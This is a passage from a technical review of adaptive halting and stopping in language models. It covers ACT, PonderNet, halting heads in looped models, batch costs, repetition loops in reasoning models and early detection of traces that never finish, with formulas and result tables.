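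The text before the second tag looked like ordinary reasoning. On a set of competition problems, it had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained the word "Wait" 22 times. The text after the tag had a median of 463 tokens and typically no "Wait". Across benchmarks, the continuation tended to be longer when DEER had cut more reasoning. DEER had moved some of the reasoning into the answer.

To find out why, the researchers increased the model's attention to the inserted tag while it wrote the answer. Second tags became much rarer, which suggests that the model had been giving the tag too little weight. Applying the same change to other tokens did not help.

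However, some of the continued reasoning had been useful. On 99 maths problems where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning after DEER's tag, the change cut the typical answer from 1,678 tokens to 777, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the total number of correct answers hardly changed. Counting only the tokens before the inserted tag can therefore overstate a method's savings and credit it with answers that depended on reasoning after the tag.

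### One threshold for easy and hard problems

Liu and Wang's agreement rule shows how a setting that works on easy problems can fail on hard ones. These are their results for R1-Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, agreement rule | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 236 | 193 |
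| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 1,959 | 496 |
| AIME24 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 8,472 | 1,522 |

On GSM8K, the easiest of the three benchmarks, the rule cuts tokens by 18% and accuracy by less than two points. A designer who tested only on GSM8K would miss the much larger loss on AIME24, where the rule reduces the number of correct answers from 22 out of 30 to four.

If the average sentence has 20 tokens, a typical GSM8K output is about 12 sentences long and a typical AIME24 output has more than 400. If the rule requires ten matching answers in a row, those answers cover most of the GSM8K output but only about 2% of the AIME24 output. The model could spend ten sentences restating the problem while making the same wrong guess after each one. In Liu and Wang's analysis of complete traces, answers on AIME24 often did not settle until about 90% of the way through, but the rule cut the average output to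 18% of its usual length.

Requiring 100 matching answers would help on AIME24, but the rule would then almost never stop a GSM8K trace early. Le and colleagues raise the same concern about looped models and recommend testing stopping rules on inputs of different difficulty without changing the settings. Separate settings for easy and hard questions would help only if the software could classify a question before the model had done most of its computation.

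## Halting heads that learn how many steps to run

A hand-built rule applies the same threshold to every input, regardless of difficulty. A halting head, like the one RL-Halting trains by trial and error, can learn to run more steps on the inputs that need them. Most other halting heads are based on two older designs, adaptive computation time and PonderNet, which use ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent is difficult here because the number of steps is a whole number. A small change to the network's weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow.

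### Adaptive computation time

With adaptive computation time (ACT), which Graves introduced, a recurrent network can update its hidden state several times for each input token instead of once. After update $n$, a halting unit turns the state $s_n$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$a_n = \sigma(w^\top s_n + b).$$

The network stops at the first update where the running total of these values reaches a threshold:

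$$N = \min\Bigl\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \ge 1-\varepsilon\Bigr\},$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the original experiments. The values are not stopping probabilities in the usual sense, but shares of a total of one. Each update before the last has the share $p_n = a_n$, and the last update gets what is left over, called the remainder:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} a_n.$$

The network then averages its outputs $y_n$ and its states, weighted by these shares:

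$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n y_n, \qquad s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n s_n.$$

Suppose the halting unit gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The running total is 0.2, then 0.5, then 1.1, so the network stops after three updates. The remainder after two updates is 0.5, so the three outputs count for 20%, 30% and 50% of the answer. This weighted average changes smoothly when the halting values change, so gradient descent can train the halting unit.

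The method assumes that an average of several states is a useful state. Graves expected this assumption to matter little, because the shares tend to concentrate on one update as training goes on.

In one test, networks had to determine whether a list of up to 64 numbers held an odd or even number of ones. Networks limited to a single update were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation time (ACT) and a low enough penalty on extra updates, the average error was below 5%. On ordinary text, ACT did not improve results much, although the networks made more updates where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the end of a sentence.

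### The ponder cost

Without a penalty for extra steps, a network with ACT would run for as long as it could. Graves therefore added a ponder cost, weighted by $\tau$, to the training loss. The cost for each input token is $N + R$.

In the example, the ponder cost is 3.5. If the second halting value rises from 0.3 towards 0.79, the cost falls smoothly towards 3.01, but the network still runs three updates. At 0.79 the running total reaches the threshold one update earlier, and the cost drops to 2.8. Training ignores this drop. It treats $N$ as a constant and reduces only $R$, so the gradient for each halting value before the last is

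$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}(s_n - s_N) - \tau,$$

where $L$ is the loss without the ponder cost. Raising $a_n$ moves weight from the last update to update $n$. The first two terms measure whether that makes the answer better or worse, and the third always favours it, by the same amount whether the network is about to save an update or nowhere near it. The last halting value gets no gradient at all. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, call the gradient biased, because reducing the remainder is only a stand-in for reducing the number of steps.

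Graves also tried penalising the expected number of steps, in a version where the halting values were true stopping probabilities. The networks learned to keep the penalty low by setting the first value just below the threshold and the next ones to zero, then stopping many updates later. For example, with 98% of the probability on the first update and 2% on the tenth, the expected number is about 1.2, but the network runs ten. The networks also made their last outputs large enough to dominate the average despite their tiny share of the probability.

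The weight $\tau$ has to be chosen by hand, and small changes to it can have large effects. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) tried seven weights on a small looped language model with a maximum of eight steps. At the two lowest weights, nearly every token ran all eight steps. At the three highest, every token stopped after one step at all but the strictest exit threshold. Only the two weights in between, 0.01 and 0.03, made the number of steps vary much from token to token, and even with those, the head could save only about 1.5 steps before a model without a halting head did as well.

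### PonderNet

Banino and colleagues replaced the shares with true stopping probabilities. If $\lambda_n$ is the stopping probability after step $n$, the chance of stopping at exactly step $n$ follows the same formula as the length of a text:

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

If the stopping probabilities at three successive steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the network stops at those steps with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected number of steps is 2.2, and unlike $N$ in ACT, it changes smoothly with the stopping probabilities.

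The loss scores the answer $\hat y_n$ at each step separately and averages the scores, rather than averaging the answers and scoring the result:

$$L = \sum_{n} p_n\, \ell(y, \hat y_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G).$$

If the three answers have losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the first part comes to 0.88. On its own, it would push all the probability to the third step, where the loss is lowest. The second part, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, pulls the probabilities towards a fixed geometric prior. This is the distribution that results from a constant stopping probability $\lambda_p$:

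$$p_G(n) = \lambda_p(1-\lambda_p)^{n-1},$$

with an average of $1/\lambda_p$ steps. The prior favours early stopping but gives every step some probability, so training keeps trying different numbers of steps. When the trained network runs, it stops at random after each step with probability $\lambda_n$, so over many inputs the steps it runs match the steps it predicts.

On the odd-or-even task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It was also easier to configure, failing only when the prior averaged about one step. When the prior averaged ten steps, the network still settled on about three. These results concern $\lambda_p$, which controls the shape of the prior. In language models, the weight $\beta$ also mattered a great deal.

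### A token that needs 3.7 steps and runs eight

Wu and colleagues at Apple trained looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and counted how many steps tokens ran. The models could run at most eight steps, and each token could stop at a different one.

In the paper's example, the halting head gives a token a 33% chance of stopping at step 1, 15% at step 2 and 18% at step 8. The other 34% is spread over steps 3 to 7. Weighting each step number by its probability gives an average of 3.7 steps, of which step 8 contributes 1.44.

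The halting head outputs probabilities, and a separate exit rule uses them to decide when to stop. The standard rule stops processing the token once the running total of its probabilities reaches a threshold, here 90%. After step 7 the total is 82%, so the token goes through all eight steps.

The rule stops at a percentile, which can be far from the average. At this threshold, a token runs every step if more than 10% of its probability is on the last one. If a head put 89% on step 1 and 11% on step 8, the average would be fewer than two steps, but the model would run all eight.

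The table shows three step counts for each model: the number expected from its head, the number its tokens took under the exit rule, and the number the hardware ran when generating 32 sequences together.

| Training loss | Parameters | Exit threshold | Expected | Realized | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 140M | 90% | 3.81 | 7.86 | |
| | 370M | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.00 |
| | 770M | 90% | 3.63 | 7.67 | |
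| | 1.3B | 90% | 3.61 | 7.61 | |
| Per-step | 140M | 30% | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| | 370M | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| | 770M | 30% | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

The heads trained with the mixture loss predicted that tokens needed fewer than half of the steps, but the tokens ran almost all of them. The prior can't explain this, because a head that matched it exactly would have stopped every token at step 6, so the heads had learned to put probability on late steps. With the per-step loss, tokens ran fewer steps than the heads predicted, because a 30% threshold stops them well before the average step.

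### Mixture and per-step losses

Let $h_t$ be a token's hidden state after step $t$. The mixture loss, which resembles ACT, averages the states and scores the one prediction made from the average. The per-step loss, which comes from PonderNet, scores a prediction from every state:

$$\text{mixture: } \ell\Bigl(y,\ \hat y\bigl(\textstyle\sum_t p_t h_t\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \text{per-step: } \sum_t p_t\, \ell\bigl(y,\ \hat y(h_t)\bigr).$$

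Both also include the pull towards the prior. A token that stops at step 3 has no states from steps 4 to 8, so the model can't compute the full average it was trained to use. It has to use the state at step 3 or an average of the first three states, and the mixture loss never trained it on either.

Wu and colleagues ran all eight steps but gave the output layers only the last state. They measured the effect in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Models trained with the mixture loss became 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte worse, while those trained with the per-step loss were unaffected. For comparison, their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24 bits per byte.

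Lowering the exit threshold makes mixture-trained models stop but worsens their predictions. With a threshold of 50%, the 370M model ran about three steps per token and was 0.17 worse than a looped model that had no halting head and always ran the same number of steps. The researchers had trained this baseline with randomly chosen numbers of steps. Stopping at random, as PonderNet does, made the actual number of steps equal the expected number but worsened predictions by about 0.2.

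### Why the per-step loss needs a strong prior

The per-step loss makes every state readable, but it didn't make tokens stop early when the prior was weak. With $\beta = 0.01$, tokens in the 370M model ran more than six of the eight steps, even when the exit rule stopped them once their cumulative halting probability reached 5%.

Each step's loss is weighted by $p_t$, the probability the head assigns to halting at step $t$, so training mostly improves the steps that already have high probability. As those steps improve, training pushes the head to assign them even more probability. In one 140M model, the expected number of steps rose from about 3.0 to 5.5 during training.

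A stronger prior, with $\beta = 0.1$, keeps enough weight on the early steps to train them. Wu and colleagues tested each loss with each prior by making every token stop after one step. For the 370M model, the stronger prior improved the per-step version by 0.27 bits per byte and left the mixture version unchanged. On a second collection of text, the stronger prior helped both versions at one step but only the per-step version at two to four steps.

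The stronger prior worsens results, at least in the smallest models. When trained with the per-step loss and run for all eight steps, the 140M model scored 1.204 with the weak prior and 1.215 with the strong one. Some of the early stopping therefore happened because the later steps had become less useful.

### What a batch pays

A server normally generates text for many users at once, and each pass through the model produces one token for every sequence in the batch. The pass can't finish until the token that runs the most steps has stopped. If each of 32 tokens independently has a 5% chance of running all eight steps, at least one will do so in 81% of passes.

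A stopped token keeps its early prediction but still goes through the remaining steps with the other tokens, so the 370M per-step model ran 4.40 steps per token even though tokens stopped after 2.83 on average.

Fewer steps also save less time than the count suggests, because some layers run only once. If $f$ is the share of the computation in the repeated layers, the cost of $t$ steps relative to eight is

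$$c(t) = (1-f) + f\,\frac{t}{8}.$$

For these models, $f$ is about 0.79, so running one step is only about three times as fast as running eight. In a timed test with 32 sequences, the 370M model ran 1.6 times as fast as it did with eight steps. It would have run about 2.3 times as fast with a fixed number of steps equal to its average.

The waiting is worse when the model reads a prompt, because it processes all of the prompt's tokens in one pass. With 2,048 tokens, each token took 2.9 steps on average but the slowest took six, and the speedup was only 1.18×.

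In generation, removing the stopped tokens from the batch before each step made the 370M and 770M models slower, because a step takes about as long for a few tokens as for 32, and regrouping the tokens adds work.

### Keys and values for stopped tokens

Generating one sequence at a time avoids the wait, but it creates a gap in the model's memory. A transformer stores two lists of numbers for each token, its keys and values, which later tokens use to draw information from it. A looped model stores a separate set at every step. If a token stops at step 3 and a later one runs to step 6, the earlier token has no stored keys and values for the later one to use at steps 4, 5 and 6.

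The software can leave the gap, or fill it with the keys and values from the step where the token stopped. It can fill the gap this way because every step uses the same weights. The table shows how much better the per-step model did than the baseline without a halting head, in bits per byte. A negative number means it did worse.

| Parameters | Whole text at once, equal realized steps | Batch of 32, equal steps paid | One at a time, gap left | One at a time, gap filled |
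|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 0.0205 | 0.0004 | −0.043 | 0.019 |
| 370M | 0.0219 | 0.0010 | −0.035 | 0.020 |
| 770M | 0.0246 | 0.0030 | −0.028 | 0.022 |

The first column is the most favourable case, because the software has the whole text in advance and computes keys and values for every token at every step. Filling the gap kept nearly all of that lead and took no measurable extra time. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why this works. The reused numbers differ by 13% to 26% from those the model would have computed, and in another looped model, Ouro, reuse was no better than keeping the first token's entries.

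### Models trained at one depth

The baseline is also weaker than it looks because its training rarely used three steps or fewer, while the halting head stops most tokens within three steps. Retraining the 140M baseline with fewer steps on average shrank the head's lead to about a third of its original size.

A stricter comparison is with a model trained to always run the same number of steps. At three steps, such a model matched the per-step model at 370M and 770M, and at five steps it was slightly better. The per-step model did not clearly beat it at any size. But the fixed model performs poorly at other depths. The 140M version, trained at three steps, worsened from 1.22 to 1.69 when run at two. The advantage of a halting head here may be that one set of weights works at many depths.

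A halting head had little to gain, because it can hardly do better than running every token for all the steps, and at 140M a model trained for three steps was only 0.02 worse than one trained for eight. Wu and colleagues recommend estimating this limit before training a head. For their 370M model at three steps, the baseline would improve by 0.020 if it ran all eight, and a model trained at eight steps would be another 0.007 better. A head could therefore beat the baseline by at most about 0.03. In batches of 32, where the comparison moves to 4.65 steps, the limit falls to about 0.01.

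These figures apply to models that gain little from extra steps. A halting head's choice of when to stop would make more difference in a model that gained more from them.

### A halting head on a frozen model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, added a loop to existing Qwen3 models. They repeated three of the middle layers, let each repetition read the states from earlier ones, and trained only the added parts.

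Their halting head makes one decision per question. To train it, they first ran each training example for up to 16 loops and recorded the loss $L_t$ after each one. The correct decision at loop $t$ is to continue if some later loop is better by more than a small margin $\delta$:

$$\min_{t' > t} L_{t'} < L_t - \delta.$$

They compared this head with the older objectives on 2,400 multiple-choice maths problems, using the model with 1.7 billion parameters.

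| Method | Accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Always two loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Always eight loops | 53.6% | 8.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet, at least two loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| RecurTrace, at least two loops | 56.9% | 2.04 |

ACT and PonderNet both stopped every question after one loop at all three penalty weights. Few questions benefited from more loops, so the pressure to stop outweighed the occasional gain. The head also couldn't change the frozen layers to make later loops more useful. In the models trained from scratch, however, tokens ran most of their steps under the weak prior, so neither objective seems to produce a sensible number of steps by itself.

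Wang and colleagues say the collapse doesn't refute either method as its inventors used it, with the whole network training together. Unlike the originals, their versions penalised the distance from the best recorded loop count instead of using the loss at each step.

RecurTrace depended on a minimum number of loops set by hand. Without that minimum, its halting head averaged 1.06 loops at the same threshold. When the minimum applied, the head stopped at exactly two loops on 97.3% of questions and ran longer on only about 65. It selected those 65 well, though, since the extra loops corrected 56 answers and made three correct answers wrong.

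The training signal also mattered. A head trained to continue whenever the current answer was wrong reached 55.7% with 2.12 loops. Some wrong answers stay wrong however long the model runs, so predicting whether another loop will help is more useful than predicting whether the question is hard.

### Ouro's gate

Ouro is a family of looped language models from 2025 that run up to four loops and have a trained halting head, which their developers call an exit gate. Wu and colleagues tested the version with 2.6 billion parameters. At the lowest threshold they reported as essentially harmless to its predictions, tokens ran an average of 3.55 loops, a saving of about a tenth. In a pass over 32 tokens, the saving was about 1%.

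The released software saves no computation by halting early. Pagadala (2026) points out in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that it runs all four loops for every token and only then uses the gate to choose which loop's state to read.

The gate may also be unnecessary. According to Pagadala, an earlier study by Andrei Popescu and colleagues found that simple measures of the model's state often matched or beat the gate. These included the model's confidence and how much its prediction had changed since the last loop, which developers already use in hand-written confidence thresholds and convergence tests.

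### How the threshold is chosen

Every such comparison depends on a threshold, and Pagadala showed that how the threshold is chosen can reverse the result. The study used the smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro on multiple-choice questions with one stopping decision each. It compared the gate with a probe trained to predict whether the model's current answer would stay the same in all later loops.

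One selection rule picked the threshold that saved the most loops while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on development questions. The other also required the upper confidence bound on that loss to be at most one point. The table shows the average saving on three sets of new questions.

| Selection rule | Trained probe | Ouro's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss within one point | 33.7% | 35.9% |
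| Upper estimate also within one point | 23.9% | 18.6% |

The gate saves more under the first rule, and the probe saves more under the second. The first rule's thresholds were too optimistic, and five of the six combinations of method and question set lost more than one point of accuracy on the new questions. Under the second rule, none of the six lost more than one point, but the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate only 0.08, so the probe's larger saving came partly from less cautious thresholds. Comparing the savings at equal accuracy would be more informative than either row.

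The probe showed no clear advantage over an untrained convergence test, which measured how much the probabilities of the answer options had changed since the previous loop. The two methods' savings differed by about 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Pagadala estimated all these savings from stored runs of all four loops, not from measured running time.

### Speedups from loops that do nothing

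A halting method can also look efficient because the model makes no use of its extra loops. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) found this in looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters, which they trained with four loops and scored after each one.

In these models, each loop adds an update to the hidden state. Write the state as $su$, where $s$ is its size and $u$ its direction. After one more loop, the direction is approximately

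$$u + \frac{b_\perp(u)}{s},$$

where $b_\perp(u)$ is the part of the update that points away from $u$. The larger the state, the less the update turns it.

Many models rescale the state to a standard size before they predict a token, so the prediction depends only on the state's direction. The training loss then does almost nothing directly to limit the size, and the layers keep adding to it. By the fourth loop, the state's average size was about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger one. Further loops barely changed the state's direction or the predictions.

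A halting rule that allowed perplexity to rise by 1% stopped this kind of model after the first of its four loops on every sequence. The rule could skip the other three loops only because the model had learned to do almost everything in the first loop.

A penalty on the size of the state kept that size around 20, and the models improved with each loop. At four loops, perplexity fell from 6.04 to 5.44 in the smaller model and from 5.35 to 4.91 in the larger one. The improved models show a smaller speedup because stopping them early now makes their predictions worse. A reported speedup therefore means little without the model's accuracy at each fixed number of loops.

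### Inputs unlike those in training

A head that has learned how many steps familiar inputs need may misjudge larger ones. Banino and colleagues tested this on the odd-or-even task. They trained networks on lists with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its average number of steps from about three to five. This is the clearest case of a halting head adapting to larger inputs than it was trained on, but it is one small task with a yes-or-no answer.

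The newer language-model experiments offer little comparable evidence. Wang and colleagues tested their models on problems that needed up to 16 steps of reasoning, twice as many as in training. But they set the number of loops to match each problem, so the result doesn't show whether the halting head would have chosen the same number. On their ordinary benchmarks, each task had its own head and threshold.

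Halting heads can stop too early on new kinds of question, even when the questions are a familiar size. Pagadala's probe did so on most of a set of questions about social situations that played no part in development. It lost 3.3 points of accuracy, although the selection rule had aimed for a loss of at most one. Ouro's gate stayed within that limit. The probe had looked better than the gate on familiar questions under the same rule, so savings on familiar questions are a poor guide to which method is safer on new kinds.

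### Where halting heads still help

Halting heads can identify which tokens benefit from more steps. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the step counts chosen by their 140M per-step model among the tokens, keeping total computation the same, the model lost about two-fifths of its lead over the baseline. Ouro's gate did far better on a similar test. At its earliest-stopping setting, its choices lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte compared with assigning the same average number of loops without regard to the token. The last loop it ran usually improved the prediction a great deal, and the first loop it skipped would have added almost nothing.

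The heads trained from scratch were less precise. In the 370M model, the hardest fifth of tokens got the most steps, but extra steps helped the middle fifth about three times as much. As with RecurTrace, a head that tracks difficulty will use steps on tokens whose predictions can't be improved.

Some of the advantage also remains in practice. At 770M, the per-step model kept a small but consistent lead in batches of 32, equivalent to about 9% more output than the baseline for the same computation and quality. Without its two-loop minimum, RecurTrace beat the best fixed number of loops on five further tasks by 0.8 to 2.4 points, although the smallest gain amounts to two questions out of 254.

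A server may not have to wait for the slowest token. Because every loop uses the same weights, the server can give a stopped token's place to a token from another sequence, even if the two are at different loops. Wu and colleagues did not try this, but they report that Kristian Schwethelm and colleagues removed the wait for Ouro in this way. The server can then save every loop that the tokens skip. For Ouro's larger version, that would still be only about a tenth of the loops if its predictions are to stay as good.

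## Reasoning models that do not stop in time

Most reasoning models end their reasoning by writing a closing tag instead of using a halting head. The tag competes with every other token at every step. A model may fail to write it because it is repeating the same text, or it may keep producing new text until its budget runs out. It may also reach the correct answer, carry on reasoning and end with a wrong one. This last failure is the hardest to detect because it looks like an ordinary mistake to the user.

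### Repetition loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times.

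This definition is deliberately strict. When they instead counted every response in which a ten-token sequence occurred ten times, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. But in nearly all the extra responses they inspected, the repetition was harmless, such as a long formula reused in the working.

These are the rates at temperature 0:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
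| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models within a family loop less, but size is only part of the explanation. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are the same size, yet one loops nine times as often as the other.

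The R1-Distill and OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning each "student" model learned by imitating reasoning traces from a "teacher". QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the smaller student's 30% looping rate must come largely from what it failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues call these failures errors in learning.

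Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They had more chances to get stuck this way when the problem was easy.

In one trace, the student model OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters and kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with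 one of the student's.

### How errors in learning cause loops

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training traces take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to restate the problem the other 30%. Restating is easy to learn. The correct step is harder, because it depends on the problem. If the student can't tell it apart from four alternatives, its best strategy under ordinary training is to divide the 70% equally among the five. In general, with a probability $p$ of restating and $n$ steps that look alike,

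$$P(\text{restate}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

Here restating the problem has a probability of 30% and each step has 14%. Greedy decoding therefore restates it, returns to the same point and restates it again, although the teacher would have moved on.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this looping in small transformers that learned to walk through a graph. Five paths led out of a junction, and only one reached the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. The loops disappeared when the paths were shorter, which made the correct choice easier to learn.

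Loops also appeared when there was nothing hard to learn. In another version, the training walks took each of the five paths equally often and returned to the start after a wrong one. The model's estimates were slightly uneven and tended to favour the same path on each return. Its top choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second choice stayed the same on 60%, even though greedy decoding never takes it, so the model wasn't simply copying its earlier moves. It reached the goal 44% of the time. The researchers saw something similar in a real trace, where OpenThinker3-1.5B restarted a divisibility argument several times and made the same mistake each time.

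The graph experiments show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not how much each contributes in real models. The evidence from real traces consists of a few examples.

A loop also becomes harder to leave as it continues, because each repetition raises the probability the model gives to the next. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes this as a falling chance of escape at each repetition. If this chance shrinks fast enough, the loop may never end, just as a sequence may never end if the end token's probability shrinks fast enough from step to step.

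That study found loops mostly in structured output. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prose prompts and 21% of the structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of the prose prompts and 16% of the structured ones. Penalising repetition during decoding can make reasoning less accurate. DRY, a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points.

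### What a higher temperature changes

At temperature $T$, the software replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

In the proof example, the chance of restating the problem is 100% at temperature 0, 90% at 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. A higher temperature therefore breaks the loop. But even at temperature 1, the correct step has a probability of only 14%, compared with 70% for the teacher, and is no more likely than any of the four wrong steps.

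The graph experiments also show that a higher temperature is an adequate fix for small errors but not for large ones. When the correct path was hard to learn and the training walks included some exploration, the model took an average of 67.4 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 24.6. When the only problem was slightly uneven estimates, the corresponding averages were 29.6 and 29.9, and the model reached the goal about 99% of the time. In the OpenThinker3 models, a higher temperature removed most of the loops, but the students' responses were still much longer than their teacher's.

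Random sampling may also be better at preventing repeated wording than at preventing circular reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted the failed attempts at AIME 2025 in which a model repeatedly resumed a line of reasoning it had already rejected. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, these made up 83% of failed attempts with greedy decoding and still 48% with nucleus sampling. For the 7B version, the share fell from 52% to 38%.

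### Reasoning until the budget runs out

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, studied runs that use the whole output budget before the model writes the closing tag. They tested seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of programming tasks. The budget was 32,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together.

Overflow was rare on short, simple functions, except in OpenReason-7B, which overflowed on 27.7% of them. On harder tasks, some models overflowed more than half the time. Qwen3-8B averaged 21.4% over all six sets, and the 14B and 32B versions overflowed far less often. Llama-R1-8B and CodeReason-7B were much worse. Even with the most helpful of several added instructions, such as a request to reason briefly, Llama-R1-8B overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%, despite the latter's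 specialised training in programming.

Several models often overflowed even when they only had to find an input that would make a short function return a given value, so the need to write a long program doesn't explain the overflow. Most of the models rarely overflowed when they had to predict the function's output, perhaps because that requires less searching.

Twist and colleagues found a loop in 94% of the overflowing traces, although the share was only 62% for OLMo3-7B. They used greedy decoding, which encourages loops, so the share may be lower under normal settings. A long trace is a warning sign, since 78% of the runs that spent more than half of the budget on reasoning contained a loop. But 99% of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer contained no detected loop, so sustained repetition is stronger evidence than length that a model is stuck.

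Forcing the closing tag helped the models that overflowed most. At the best of the limits tested, CodeReason-7B's accuracy rose by almost 20 points. Llama-R1-8B's generated tokens per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. The researchers picked these limits after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one in advance would probably gain less.

Suppressing repetition doesn't necessarily make a model finish. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits to a model's neurons that reduced exact repetition. The edits could not supply facts that the models didn't know, and on difficult factual questions, edited models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often kept correcting themselves in new words until they reached the token limit. One used thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode.

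*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also separates the two failures. In 30% to 40% of traces with no prospect of success, the model kept proposing new attempts without identifying them as futile. The share of these traces stuck in exact repetition fell from 13% to 2% as the problems got harder. This doesn't directly contradict the AIME results, which give loops as a share of all responses rather than of futile ones.

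### Small models that never close their reasoning

Developers at the software company JetBrains encountered this problem while comparing their own model with others. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) report in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never wrote the tag that closes their reasoning on a "non-trivial fraction" of prompts. Without a cap, the models' benchmark scores were close to zero. The developers limited every reasoning model they tested to 32,000 reasoning tokens, a figure they call generous but arbitrary.

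Kojic and colleagues report that larger models in the same families stop much more reliably. They suspect the smallest ones lacked reinforcement learning on their own outputs, which would have exposed them to the consequences of not finishing. The evidence from AIME is mixed. QwQ-32B, which had such training, rarely loops, but a light round of reinforcement learning made no real difference to Phi-4-reasoning. Kojic and colleagues also used greedy decoding for most of their tests, so some of the endless traces may have been loops that a higher temperature would have broken.

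### Predicting which traces will not finish

If software could detect early that a trace would never close, it could abandon the trace and save most of the tokens. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tried this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 200 older AIME problems.

With a limit of 10,000 tokens, 56.5% of the traces ended on their own, and 96.5% of those gave the right answer. The other 43.5% were still running at the limit, and only 11.5% of them were right. The gap in accuracy remained within each level of difficulty, so harder problems don't fully explain it. Some of the unfinished traces might have finished with a larger token limit.

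The researchers then reran the problems and recorded the model's hidden states. This time 62% of the traces closed. They attribute the difference to sampling variation, but they used greedy decoding, which should give the same traces for the same problems. Small numerical differences may have changed some outcomes, in which case part of what they were trying to predict was close to chance.

They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at token 150 to predict whether the trace would close. They measured its success with the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random trace that closes above a random trace that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best of the model's 28 layers gave 0.608. This score is probably too high, because they picked the best layer after seeing the results and replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value.

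A second comparison used nine positions between tokens 50 and 300. Probes on the hidden state scored an average of 0.035 higher than probes that used only visible signs, such as repeated phrases and uncertainty about the next token, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.063$).

Oladri and colleagues accept that the signal is too weak for practical use. As a rough illustration, suppose the probe's scores formed two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that caught half of the 76 traces that never closed would also abandon about 43 of the 124 that would have closed, most of which would have been correct.

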